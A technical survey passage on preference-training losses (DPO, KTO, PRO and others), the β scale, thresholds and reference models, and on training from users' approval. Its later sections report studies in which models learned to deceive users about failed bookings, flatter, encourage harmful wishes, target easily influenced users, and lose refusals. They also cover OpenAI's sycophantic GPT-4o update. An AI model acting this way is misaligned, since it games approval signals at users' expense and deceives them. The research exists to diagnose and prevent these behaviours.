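The freedom that helps pairwise losses in this account is a danger in another, because it lets both responses become less likely, and the lost probability then moves to other responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses. It calls the displacement benign when the probability goes to equally good responses, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones.

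At a low β, even a good response can have a negative target score, so a falling probability isn't wrong in itself. But the lost probability has to go to better responses, and a pair of labels doesn't guarantee that it will.

The problem appeared in a very simple setting, in which a model was trained with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answers were single words. The figures are averages over ten prompts.

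| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Notable gains elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When "Yes" was preferred over "No", the displacement was benign because the probability moved to other spellings of "Yes". When the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings, the probability often moved to words with the opposite meaning.

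The reason lies in how a model represents words. Each token has a vector, and the model's preference for a token is the inner product of that vector with its internal representation of the text so far. One step of training on a pair changes the log-probability of any other token z by an amount proportional to

⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩

plus a term that is the same for all such tokens. Here W_z, W_w and W_l are the vectors of z, the preferred token and the rejected one. Suppose, for illustration, that "No" is (−2, 1) and "Never" is (−3, 0), where the first coordinate runs from negative to positive meaning. The difference is (1, 1), because subtracting removes most of what the two words share. "Yes", at (2, 1), has an inner product of 3 with that difference, while "Nope", at (−2, 0), has −2. Training therefore favours "Yes" over "Nope", although both words in the pair were refusals to agree.

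For longer responses, the theory also involves the model's hidden representations at every token. Razin and colleagues turn it into a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

where H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden representations over each response. They trained models on small sets of UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. The higher the score, the more the preferred responses' log-probability fell, and at low scores it rose. Counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the fall.

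The most serious result came from safety training, in which the researchers had two models write pairs of responses to unsafe prompts, marked refusals as preferred, and trained the models with DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one good refusal to favour another. Training only on pairs of two harmful responses also did damage.

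Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less.

Labeling each response separately would have marked both refusals as good. But splitting the existing pairs into single responses for a pointwise loss would still have left one refusal labeled "bad". The failure therefore comes partly from the pairwise loss, which constrains the difference between the two responses' scores but not their level, and partly from comparisons that force a choice between two equally good answers.

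### Proximalized preference optimisation

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the free level to the part of DPO's loss that keeps the model near its reference. They imagine averaging the loss over every pair of responses that some distribution could produce. Its gradient is then the same as that of

−(average of s(y) · score(y)) + ½ · (average over pairs of KL(½ ‖ σ(score(y₁) − score(y₂))))

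where s(y) is the probability that y beats another randomly chosen response, minus ½. The KL term compares a fair coin with one whose chance of heads is σ of the score gap.

The left-hand term treats each response on its own, so DPO's loss already contains a pointwise signal. The right-hand term needs no labels. If it covers every response, it reaches zero only when all the scores are equal, meaning the trained model matches the reference. Standard DPO computes this term only on the labelled pair, where it restrains only the gap between the two scores. As with REBEL's squared loss, the overall level of the scores is not fixed because the other responses are left out.

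Their method, PRO, restores them cheaply by treating all unlabelled responses as one giant response. Its probability is one minus the probabilities of the labelled responses. Any particular long response is so improbable that this is almost exactly 1 under both models, and the experiments simply set the giant response's score to zero. For pairs, PRO is then DPO plus a pull on each score towards zero. For a single label, the loss is

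−s · score − (α/2) · [log σ(score) + log σ(−score)]

where s is +½ for a good response and −½ for a bad one, and α sets the strength of the pull. The loss is lowest when σ(score) = ½ + s/α. With α = 2.5, good responses have a target of +0.85 and bad ones −0.85.

This stops the scores from drifting, but the level is the same for every prompt rather than −V(x). If users approve each response to a prompt 90% of the time, PRO's target score for each is 0.66, when the right score is zero.

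The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and tried several values of β for each method. IFEval, in the last column, tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.7 | 4.87 | 2.4 |
| DPO | 18.4 | 5.52 | 19.2 |
| KTO | 17.4 | 5.98 | 25.7 |
| NCA | 17.2 | 6.03 | 26.4 |
| PRO, pairs | 20.2 | 6.06 | 29.0 |
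| PRO, split into single labels | 20.5 | 6.06 | 30.1 |

Splitting the pairs did not hurt PRO on UltraFeedback, even though the researchers reused a value of α chosen to make the two versions match on a different dataset, Anthropic's HH. DPO kept an advantage on ARC, a science test, where it scored 61.8, compared with 61.3 for PRO with pairs and 59.8 for PRO with single labels.

On HH, with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and β = 0.1, DPO's answers grew much longer as its win rate fell, while PRO's results stayed steady. KTO was also unstable, despite its pointwise loss. Its answers grew from an average of 114 tokens to 236, and its win rate fell by 6.6 points. Guo and colleagues suspect that good responses seen later in training had already become so unlikely that KTO's shrinking weights could not make them likely again.

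PRO also needed careful tuning. With 99% of the good responses removed, its win rate was 5.6% at the usual α, and the model produced repetitive nonsense. Raising α to 17.5 brought the win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% for the full dataset.

### Where the evidence conflicts

Both sides agree that pairwise losses ignore the level common to both responses. They disagree about whether this matters, partly because they measured different things. Chat benchmarks measure average answer quality, and Razin and colleagues themselves infer from DPO's success at instruction following that displacement there is often benign. A pairwise loss can therefore beat a pointwise loss on AlpacaEval and still be a poor choice for teaching refusals from pairs of near-identical answers.

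The disagreement over adding pointwise terms to DPO is harder to resolve. Cal-DPO and PRO both add them, but Cal-DPO performed worse than DPO in one study and PRO performed better than DPO in the other. Cal-DPO's terms push the two scores towards distant targets, while PRO's pull them back towards zero, so whether fixing the level of the scores helps or hurts may depend on where the loss fixes it.

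The studies conflict on NCA. On MT-Bench, Guo and colleagues found NCA ahead of DPO by 6.03 to 5.52, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues found DPO ahead by 5.31 to 5.09 on their larger Llama model. The studies used different judges, starting models and tuning. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for every method, while Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO's best rate was 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for Mistral. Because Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a larger search, their results are better evidence about DPO and NCA, but they did not test PRO.

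Neither study compares the losses on labels that are real judgements of single responses. Jung and colleagues came closer with BCO. They trained four models on HelpSteer2's ratings, and BCO beat DPO on all four, but they used the same learning rate for every method. HelpSteer2's annotators later supplied comparisons as well, so the same responses could be used to test both losses, each tuned separately, on both ratings and comparisons.

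## Setting the scale, the threshold and the reference model

Whichever loss a developer picks, training has to convert a label into a change in log-probability, and β sets the exchange rate. At its target, a response's log-ratio is

log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = (r(x,y) − V(x))/β

Two responses to the same prompt share V(x), so each point of difference between their rewards should add 1/β nats to the difference between their log-ratios to the reference model. On a scale of 1 to 5 with β = 0.1, one point adds 10 nats. Training should then multiply the probability of an answer rated 5, relative to an answer rated 4, by about 22,000.

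### How many nats one point is worth

Suppose the reference model's answers to some prompt earn each of the five ratings 20% of the time. These are the factors by which the best model changes each answer's probability:

| Rating | β = 0.1 (V = 4.84) | β = 1 (V = 3.84) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1/4,400 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1/97,000,000 | 0.43 |
| 2 | below one in a trillion | 0.16 |
| 1 | below one in a trillion | 0.06 |

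At β = 0.1, the best model almost never gives an answer rated 4, even though most raters would call such an answer good. Few raters are consistent enough to justify avoiding those answers so strongly.

A narrow scale causes the opposite problem. On Magpie-Air prompts, the reward model that Matrenok and colleagues used gave the starting Llama model an average of 0.152 and the best version trained with QRPO 0.197. Dividing that difference by β = 0.1 gives less than half a nat. For REBEL, which trains on raw reward differences, they tried values of β from 10⁻⁶ to 0.01. For coding, they raised this range a hundredfold, with one factor of ten to match the larger reward differences and another to make training more cautious. They raised QRPO's range only tenfold because ranks have the same units in both tasks. They did not change DPO's range.

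Multiplying all rewards and β by the same number leaves every target unchanged, so a value of β means little without the units of the reward. With binary labels, β instead sets how far a response must move before the loss treats it as clearly good or bad. A score 2.2 above BCO's threshold means a predicted 90% chance of a thumbs-up, and reaching that score at β = 0.1 takes a move of 22 nats. Hugging Face's documentation pages *KTO Trainer* and *BCO Trainer* list 0.1 as the default β for both methods in TRL, a widely used open-source training library. BCO is still in the library's experimental module.

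### Rescaling the labels

| Change | What it removes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Standardise over the dataset | the scale's units and overall average | leaves rater leniency and prompt shifts |
| Standardise within each rater | leniency, and how widely a rater spreads marks | also removes real differences between the answers that raters saw |
| Standardise within each prompt | prompt shifts and differences in spread | needs several responses per prompt |
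| Rank against the reference model's responses | units, prompt shifts and uneven steps | discards the size of differences |
| Raise β | nothing, but shrinks every target | weakens good and bad information alike |

Richemond and colleagues standardised rewards over the whole dataset for DRO. This makes β easier to carry over from one dataset to another, but its value still has to be chosen. If ratings from 1 to 5 already have a standard deviation of about 1, dividing by it changes almost nothing, and at β = 0.1 one rating point still corresponds to 10 nats. DRO did best at β = 1, where one standard deviation corresponds to 1 nat.

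Standardising scores within each rater works when raters see answers of similar quality. If a lenient rater gives three answers 5, 4 and 4 and a strict one gives 3, 2 and 2, both sets become +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. But if the second rater's scores were lower because the answers were worse, standardising removes a real difference of two points.

Subtracting the mean of a prompt's ratings and then dividing by their standard deviation can exaggerate small differences. The 5 becomes +1.73 whether the ratings are 4, 4, 4 and 5 or 1, 1, 1 and 5. Subtracting the mean without dividing gives +0.75 in the first case and +3 in the second. Neither method works for a log with only one response per prompt.

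For such a log, a reasonable start is to correct for raters who have many labels each, standardise the result over the dataset, and try β near 1 before lower values. These steps don't remove the prompt constant, which causes error unless the method learns it.

### Turning ratings into thumbs

KTO and BCO need binary labels, so a developer with ratings must choose a threshold that separates good responses from bad ones. For their KTO baseline, Richemond and colleagues used the batch average, while Jung and colleagues counted only a rating of 5 as good.

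Here are eight invented ratings in two batches of four, with means of 4.5 and 2.5. The "reshuffled" column puts A, C, F and H in the first batch and the rest in the second, giving means of 3.25 and 3.75.

| Response | First batch | Rating | Above batch mean | Above batch mean, reshuffled | Only 5 is good | 4 or 5 is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | good | good | good | good |
| B | 1 | 5 | good | good | good | good |
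| C | 1 | 4 | bad | good | bad | good |
| D | 1 | 4 | bad | good | bad | good |
| E | 2 | 4 | good | good | bad | good |
| F | 2 | 3 | good | bad | bad | bad |
| G | 2 | 2 | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| H | 2 | 1 | bad | bad | bad | bad |

In the original batches, F is labeled good with a rating of 3, while C and D are labeled bad with a rating of 4. Reshuffling the batches flips all three labels, although the ratings stay the same. Larger batches make such flips rarer, but using the mean of the whole dataset avoids them without extra computation. The strict fixed cut of 5 labels E and F bad, whereas the original batch means labeled them good. Lowering the cut to 4 flips C, D and E to good.

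A fixed threshold is stable, but it can make the label depend on the type of task. When Jung and colleagues applied theirs to GPT-3.5's responses in UltraFeedback, open-ended chat tasks had a fairly even mix of good and bad labels, while question-answering tasks had far fewer good ones. BCO's original step of reweighting the bad labels by prompt improved results in all six of their tests on such data. TRL still offers this step and limits the weights to between 0.5 and 10.

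Setting a threshold for pass rates needs similar care. Matrenok and colleagues point out that a program can pass 99% of its tests and fail one test whose correct answer the problem never specified. If "good" means passing every test, this program gets the same label as one that passes none.

The right cut also depends on β. In the example with equal shares of each rating, V is 3.84 at β = 1, so answers rated 4 or 5 should become more likely, which matches a cut at 4. At β = 0.1, V is 4.84, so only answers rated 5 should become more likely, which matches a cut at 5. Hugging Face's TRL documentation recommends APO-Zero, its alternative to the KTO loss, when the good responses are better than the model's default output. By that standard, a developer should compare the cut with the quality of the model's usual answers, because an answer can satisfy a user and still be worse than those.

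### Fine-tuning first on the same data

Before training on the labels, a developer can fine-tune the model on the responses marked good and use the result as both the starting point and the reference. All the scores still start at zero, but the model already writes more like the dataset.

Matrenok and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on the preferred responses before training them with each method. The table shows the average reward on new prompts for the models trained with QRPO. The model's own responses are the best and worst of six that it wrote before QRPO training.

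| Model and training responses | Magpie-Air, directly | Magpie-Air, fine-tuned first | UltraFeedback, directly | UltraFeedback, fine-tuned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, dataset's responses | 0.188 | 0.197 | 0.147 | 0.150 |
| Llama, own responses | 0.179 | 0.185 | 0.151 | 0.144 |
| Mistral, dataset's responses | 0.178 | 0.189 | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Mistral, own responses | 0.176 | 0.185 | 0.147 | 0.143 |

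Fine-tuning first helped in every row on Magpie-Air, whose responses come from a stronger model. On UltraFeedback, it hurt when the model then trained on its own responses. The pattern was similar for the other methods. Across QRPO, DPO, REBEL and SimPO, all eight selected Magpie-Air models had been fine-tuned first, but only four of the eight UltraFeedback models had.

Whether the extra fine-tuning stage helps depends mostly on the quality of the data. Fine-tuning alone raised Llama's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.1% to 23.0% with Magpie-Air, but lowered it to 9.8% with UltraFeedback. The stage makes sense if the good responses in the data are better than what the model already writes, which a developer can check by scoring a sample of each.

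### Responses that the reference model would hardly ever write

Logged responses from another system can have very low probabilities under the reference model. Their scores still start at zero, but the target only sets how far their log-probabilities should move from those low values. If a good response has a log-probability of −300 nats and its target is a rise of 1.6 nats, it should end at −298.4. The model will still almost never write it, so any benefit has to come from similar responses that it does write. Fine-tuning first can raise the probability further because it doesn't stop at a target rise.

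Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured a related effect with DPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback at β = 0.1 and tested it on new pairs. The better response had the higher score in 71.8% of pairs but the higher probability in only 49.5%. In many pairs, training had raised the better response's probability relative to the other's, but not enough to make it the more probable one. At β = 0.005 the figures were 76.6% and 70.4%, because a lower β allows larger changes.

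That didn't make the lowest β the best choice. These are the length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2 for the same Mistral model and for Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2:

| β | Mistral | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | degenerate text |

The best setting for Mistral left Tulu 2 worse than before training, so a β from another model's published recipe is only a starting point.

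### A stronger model as the reference

The reference model can differ from the starting model. Liu and colleagues also tried two stronger models as the reference, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The table gives the best AlpacaEval 2 score over several values of β.

| Reference model | Training Mistral | Training Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model itself | 16.3 | 10.5 |
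| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.3 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.4 | 11.2 |

Each model gained from the reference in its own family and did worse with the reference from the other family, even though Llama 3 was by far the strongest model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the trained model and its reference must be similar, but they had no good way to measure similarity.

Part of the gain from using a different reference model may come from imitating it. When the reference is not the model that training starts from, the scores no longer start at zero, and a large β pulls the trained model towards the reference. The reference scored 20.6. Mistral scored 20.3 at β = 1 and still scored 18.7 at β = 10, where the preferences should have little influence.

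These experiments used comparisons, so the level of the scores didn't matter, but it would with single labels. If the reference were a different model from the starting one, every logged response would begin with a score that reflects the difference between the two, and the loss would treat that difference as an error to correct. Unless a developer wants the model to imitate a different reference, the starting model is the safer choice for a pointwise loss. Updating the reference to newer copies of the model during training, as Kimi's method does, also avoids the mismatch.

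### Storing the reference log-probabilities

A frozen reference model always gives a response the same log-probability, so a developer can compute these values once and save them, and the model doesn't have to stay in memory during training. This frees about 16 gigabytes for a reference model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each. It also saves a pass through the reference model for every response in every epoch after the first.

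The stored data are small, at one number per response. KTO needs a second number for each mismatched pair, so TRL keeps the examples in a fixed order to preserve the pairs. In TRL's KTO trainer, precomputation doesn't work with streamed datasets, image data, updates to the reference model during training, or Liger Kernel, a set of memory-saving routines. Changing the prompt template or how the program cuts long responses makes the stored numbers wrong. A simple check is to compute the scores before the first update, when they should all be zero, up to rounding.

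### Why long responses swing more

The score is a sum over tokens, so the same change to every token changes the score of a long response more than that of a short one. Hugging Face's example code for writing a custom trainer sums log-probabilities over tokens like this. Even if the changes are independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats per token, the total has a standard deviation of 1 nat for a 100-token response and 3.2 nats for a 1,000-token one.

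The target doesn't grow with response length. In the 40% example with β = 0.5, a good response should gain 0.73 nats, which is 0.0073 per token for the short response and 0.00073 for the long one. A squared loss such as DRO's reduces the long response's gain when it overshoots the target. Under KTO, a long response reaches the flat part of the loss sooner and loses its influence on training. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* lists a loss that divides by length, as SimPO does, but TRL's KTO trainer has no such option.

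A penalty on the whole response also allows extreme changes to single tokens. Lowering one token's log-probability by 10 nats changes the score as much as lowering each of 100 tokens' by 0.1. Liu and colleagues found that after DPO training, the token that ends a response had lost more probability than any other common token, falling by a factor of more than 10,000 on average. The drop was larger at lower β, and responses generally grew longer. Without the reference model, Mistral's answers became 3.6 times as long as before training, compared with 1.8 times under ordinary DPO, and its AlpacaEval score was 12.8 instead of 16.3.

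TRL's KTO trainer can add another length problem because it cuts sequences after 1,024 tokens by default. When a long answer is cut, the user's label still applies to the whole text, but the model trains only on the beginning, without the end marker.

### QRPO's length analysis

Labels can also favour length directly, if raters or reward models rate answers higher for being long. Matrenok and colleagues checked for this by having the best model from each method answer test prompts, then comparing each answer's length with its score. Some prompts call for longer answers than others, so they measured length in standard deviations from the reference model's usual length on the same prompt.

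With DPO and SimPO, longer answers tended to have higher scores. SimPO's answers were shorter on average than DPO's, but the trend was just as strong. It was much weaker with QRPO and REBEL. All four methods used the same reward model, ArmoRM, whose developers had trained it to counteract length bias. Matrenok and colleagues conjecture that ArmoRM's numerical scores reflect this correction, and that converting them into preferred and rejected answers discards it.

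REBEL's result fits, because REBEL uses the size of each reward difference. REBEL trains on pairs, so the benefit, if real, doesn't depend on single-response labels. QRPO's result fits less well, because in the main comparison, on Magpie-Air, its labels were only 0 or 1 and didn't preserve the exact reward values. The selected models also differed in β, so something other than the format of the signal may explain the difference in results.

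A weak trend doesn't guarantee short answers either. QRPO's best Llama model on UltraFeedback had an AlpacaEval win rate of 65.6% without length control and 49.8% with it, which suggests its answers were long.

For evaluation, Matrenok and colleagues adjusted the rewards as well. They standardised reward and length within each prompt, using the reference model's responses, and fitted a straight line with slope k to the trained model's answers. The adjusted reward is

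r − k · (standardised length) · (standard deviation of the prompt's rewards)

If k = 0.3 and the rewards on a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.02, an answer two standard deviations longer than average has its reward reduced by 0.012. This penalty removes any linear relation between reward and length, including the part that exists because some longer answers are better.

### Checking a run

TRL's KTO trainer logs the mean scores of good and bad responses and the margin between them. Its documentation treats a growing margin as a sign of improvement, but very different runs can have the same margin:

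| Mean score, good | Mean score, bad | Margin | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | −0.6 | 1 | good responses are more likely and bad ones less likely |
| −2 | −3 | 1 | both are less likely, and other responses have gained |
| +3 | +2 | 1 | the model is imitating the log, including its bad responses |

The second row isn't always a fault, since most targets are negative at a low β. When Matrenok and colleagues trained QRPO on the model's own responses, the average log-probability fell at every β from 0.0001 to 0.1. Preferred responses can also become less likely at first, even when they should gain overall. This happened in one run at β = 0.1, before they rose above their starting point. The average targets in that run were about +0.14 for preferred responses and −0.32 for rejected ones, so the early updates mostly pushed probabilities down. It is more useful to compare the mean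 scores with the mean targets.

Absolute log-probabilities show how likely the model is to write the responses it trains on. A rise from −300 to −290 nats gives a score of +1 at β = 0.1, but the response remains extremely unlikely. Replacing the reference model resets every score to zero, but absolute log-probabilities stay comparable before and after the change.

To measure how far the model has moved from the reference model, a developer can sample responses from it and average their log-ratios, which estimates the KL divergence. If the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 8 nats, 64 samples give an error of about 1 nat. The KL value in TRL's KTO log can't replace this estimate because it comes from mismatched prompts and responses. For the logged value, Hugging Face recommends at least four examples per device and warns that a large total batch doesn't make up for a small one on each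 device.

A plot of predicted against actual labels on held-out data shows whether the scores have the right level as well as the right order. For DRO, the predicted label is the score plus V_φ(x), and for BCO, the predicted chance of a thumbs-up is σ(score − δ). If 200 responses have predictions near 80% but only 120 have a thumbs-up, the model is overconfident in that range. Separate plots for each type of prompt can reveal errors that cancel in the total, such as predictions that are too low on easy prompts and too high on hard ones. KTO doesn't suit this test, because it has no target score and even a well-trained model would look overconfident.

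Reading and scoring new responses is still necessary, even with these checks. Matrenok and colleagues found that DPO's loss, margin and accuracy didn't reliably predict the quality of the model's responses. They instead saved five checkpoints from each run and chose between them by the rewards their new answers to validation prompts received.

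## When the labels are users' approval

Even a well-calibrated model predicts only how often users will approve of a response. Users give this approval without being paid, but how much a developer should trust it depends on which users give it, what they are asking for, and what they are reacting to.

### Who clicks, and on what

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on the heart emoji that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Users give one to only about 0.1% of messages. The hearts cluster in conversations where people bond with the chatbot, ask for recommendations or want help with personal writing, and users often give them when saying goodbye.

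The team turned these reactions into a million training examples, labelling a response 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it had none, so a 0 doesn't mean that a user complained. If half of all responses are good, only good ones get hearts, and 0.1% of all responses get one, then 99.8% of the good responses are still labelled 0. Ma and colleagues point out that KTO and BCO assume responses labelled bad really are worse. A missing heart is much weaker evidence of that than a thumbs-down.

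Meta's 8-billion-parameter classifier predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts in live tests. But it was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and it sometimes scored appropriate refusals low, because users seldom reward a refusal. Filtering such cases out of the training data made little difference.

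Users also give feedback in words. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public chat logs, LMSYS and WildChat, and found that complaints were common in later turns while praise was rare. In both logs, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many of the praised responses came from conversations where users tried to get around the model's safety training and encouraged the model when it complied. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were the best-written ones, so praise can mean different things in different logs.

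They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models with KTO, treating praised responses as good and criticised ones as bad:

| | Vicuna: MT-Bench | Vicuna: WildBench | Mistral: MT-Bench | Mistral: WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on LMSYS | 6.09 | 21.3 | 3.88 | −18.8 |
| KTO on WildChat | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |

Mistral improved, mostly with WildChat data, while Vicuna gained almost nothing on MT-Bench and got worse on WildBench. GPT-4o-mini did the labelling and may have added to the noise from users. In fully annotated conversations, it told praise, complaints and other messages apart only 55% of the time.

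Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that complaints are more useful than such results suggest. They inserted errors into good answers, for instance by swapping cause and effect, and asked models to revise the answers. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fixed 77.9% of the errors when given a simulated user's complaint and 42.7% without one. For real complaints from chat logs, the figures were 53% and 26%. The automatic check behind the last two figures agreed only weakly with human annotators, so the test with inserted errors is better evidence.

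A written complaint, unlike a thumbs-down, explains what went wrong. It can also show that the problem concerns only one user. In an example from the paper, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. If the user had clicked thumbs-down instead, training would have made a good recipe less likely for everyone. A model classified only 47.9% of the real complaints as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

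### What Meta found in production

Han and colleagues used the heart classifier as a reward for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each:

| Weight on the heart reward | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
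| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

A later Meta team decided against using such signals directly. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report on 15 versions of the model behind the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained classifiers to predict thumbs-up and other reactions, but found four biases that reinforcement learning could exploit:

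- Users often ignore a clarifying question and click on the final answer, so the classifier favours long answers over questions.
- Many clicks come at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative labels varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the classifier can do well by recognising the use.
- The classifier pays too much attention to the user's mood in earlier turns.

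A correct prompt constant would remove the effects of the use and the earlier mood, which are part of the prompt, but not the effect of users' preference for long answers or friendly endings. The team relied mainly on comparisons by trained annotators and used the thumbs-up classifier only to help rank sampled responses for fine-tuning.

### Simulated users who can be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model might learn from users whose approval is a poor guide to their interests. They built four settings:

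| Setting | What earns approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | support for a harmful wish | to encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | no mention of a failed booking | to lie about the booking, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | the user trying something harmful and enjoying it | to leave out the risks |
| Politics | agreement | to agree strongly, even with extreme views |

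A language model played each user and rated the responses from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on them with KTO at β = 0.1, and repeated the process with fresh conversations. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had undergone safety training and behaved well in nearly all cases, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The same happened with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

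In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users reward sound advice and a minority reward encouragement. The model could see notes about each user, which hinted at who was easily influenced. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while treating everyone else properly. It also learned to target users who liked red when favourite colour was the only difference in the notes.

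How the researchers chose the labels may help explain why 2% was enough. In their pseudocode, they pool all conversations and select a sixteenth (6.25%) as thumbs-up examples. If the easily influenced users gave the highest ratings, they could supply almost a third of those examples.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix in safety data, including Anthropic's HH comparisons split into good and bad responses. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were a poor measure of the harm even before the safety data was added, because the harmful models often scored about the same as the original.

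The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before training. The team tried versions of this filter with a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale, and one that used the removed conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. In the therapy and politics settings, the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

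The experiments had no real users, and some of the settings are artificial, since every booking fails. The experiments show that this kind of targeting can emerge, but not how often it would in a real product. The researchers attribute the targeting to the feedback, not to KTO. They saw similar results when they instead fine-tuned the model on the highest-rated conversations, although the model learned more slowly and less reliably.

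### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real case followed a few months later, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so probably amplified the problem. It doesn't say that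 this feedback alone caused the sycophancy, and it gives no figures for the effect of each change. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because its offline evaluations looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. The metrics in such user tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, so a bias towards agreeable answers could have affected the evaluation as well as the training. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

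### Wrong labels, short-sighted labels and over-trust

These cases show three faults. A label can be wrong, as when a user approves of a booking that never went through. It can be short-sighted, meaning that the user does like the response but it doesn't serve their interests. Or it can carry some useful information that training takes too far, as with Meta's model and its goodbyes.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide the best evidence from real users that approval labels can be short-sighted. They used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead them to judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. Severe cases of distorted beliefs, the most common severe type, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of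 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm had above-average thumbs-up rates. Some users who sent personal messages written by Claude later regretted it, and a thumbs-up given at the time can't reflect that regret. The researchers caution that the ratings might also reflect users' lasting wish to defer to the model.

Suppose a flattering answer gets a thumbs-up from 80% of users and a frank one from 60%, although the frank one serves them better. The reference model gives each a probability of 50%. With the exact prompt constant and β = 0.1, the best model gives the flattering answer 88% of the time. Raising β to 1 lowers this to 55%, but it would shrink a real improvement of the same size just as much. If users instead compared the two answers directly and judged by the same taste, the flattering one would still usually win.

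| Fault | Better constant | Larger β | Comparison format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | corrects only errors shared by every response to a prompt | limits the damage, but also what correct labels teach | cancels the same shared errors |
| Short-sighted label | no help | limits the damage | no help if the same users judge in the same way |
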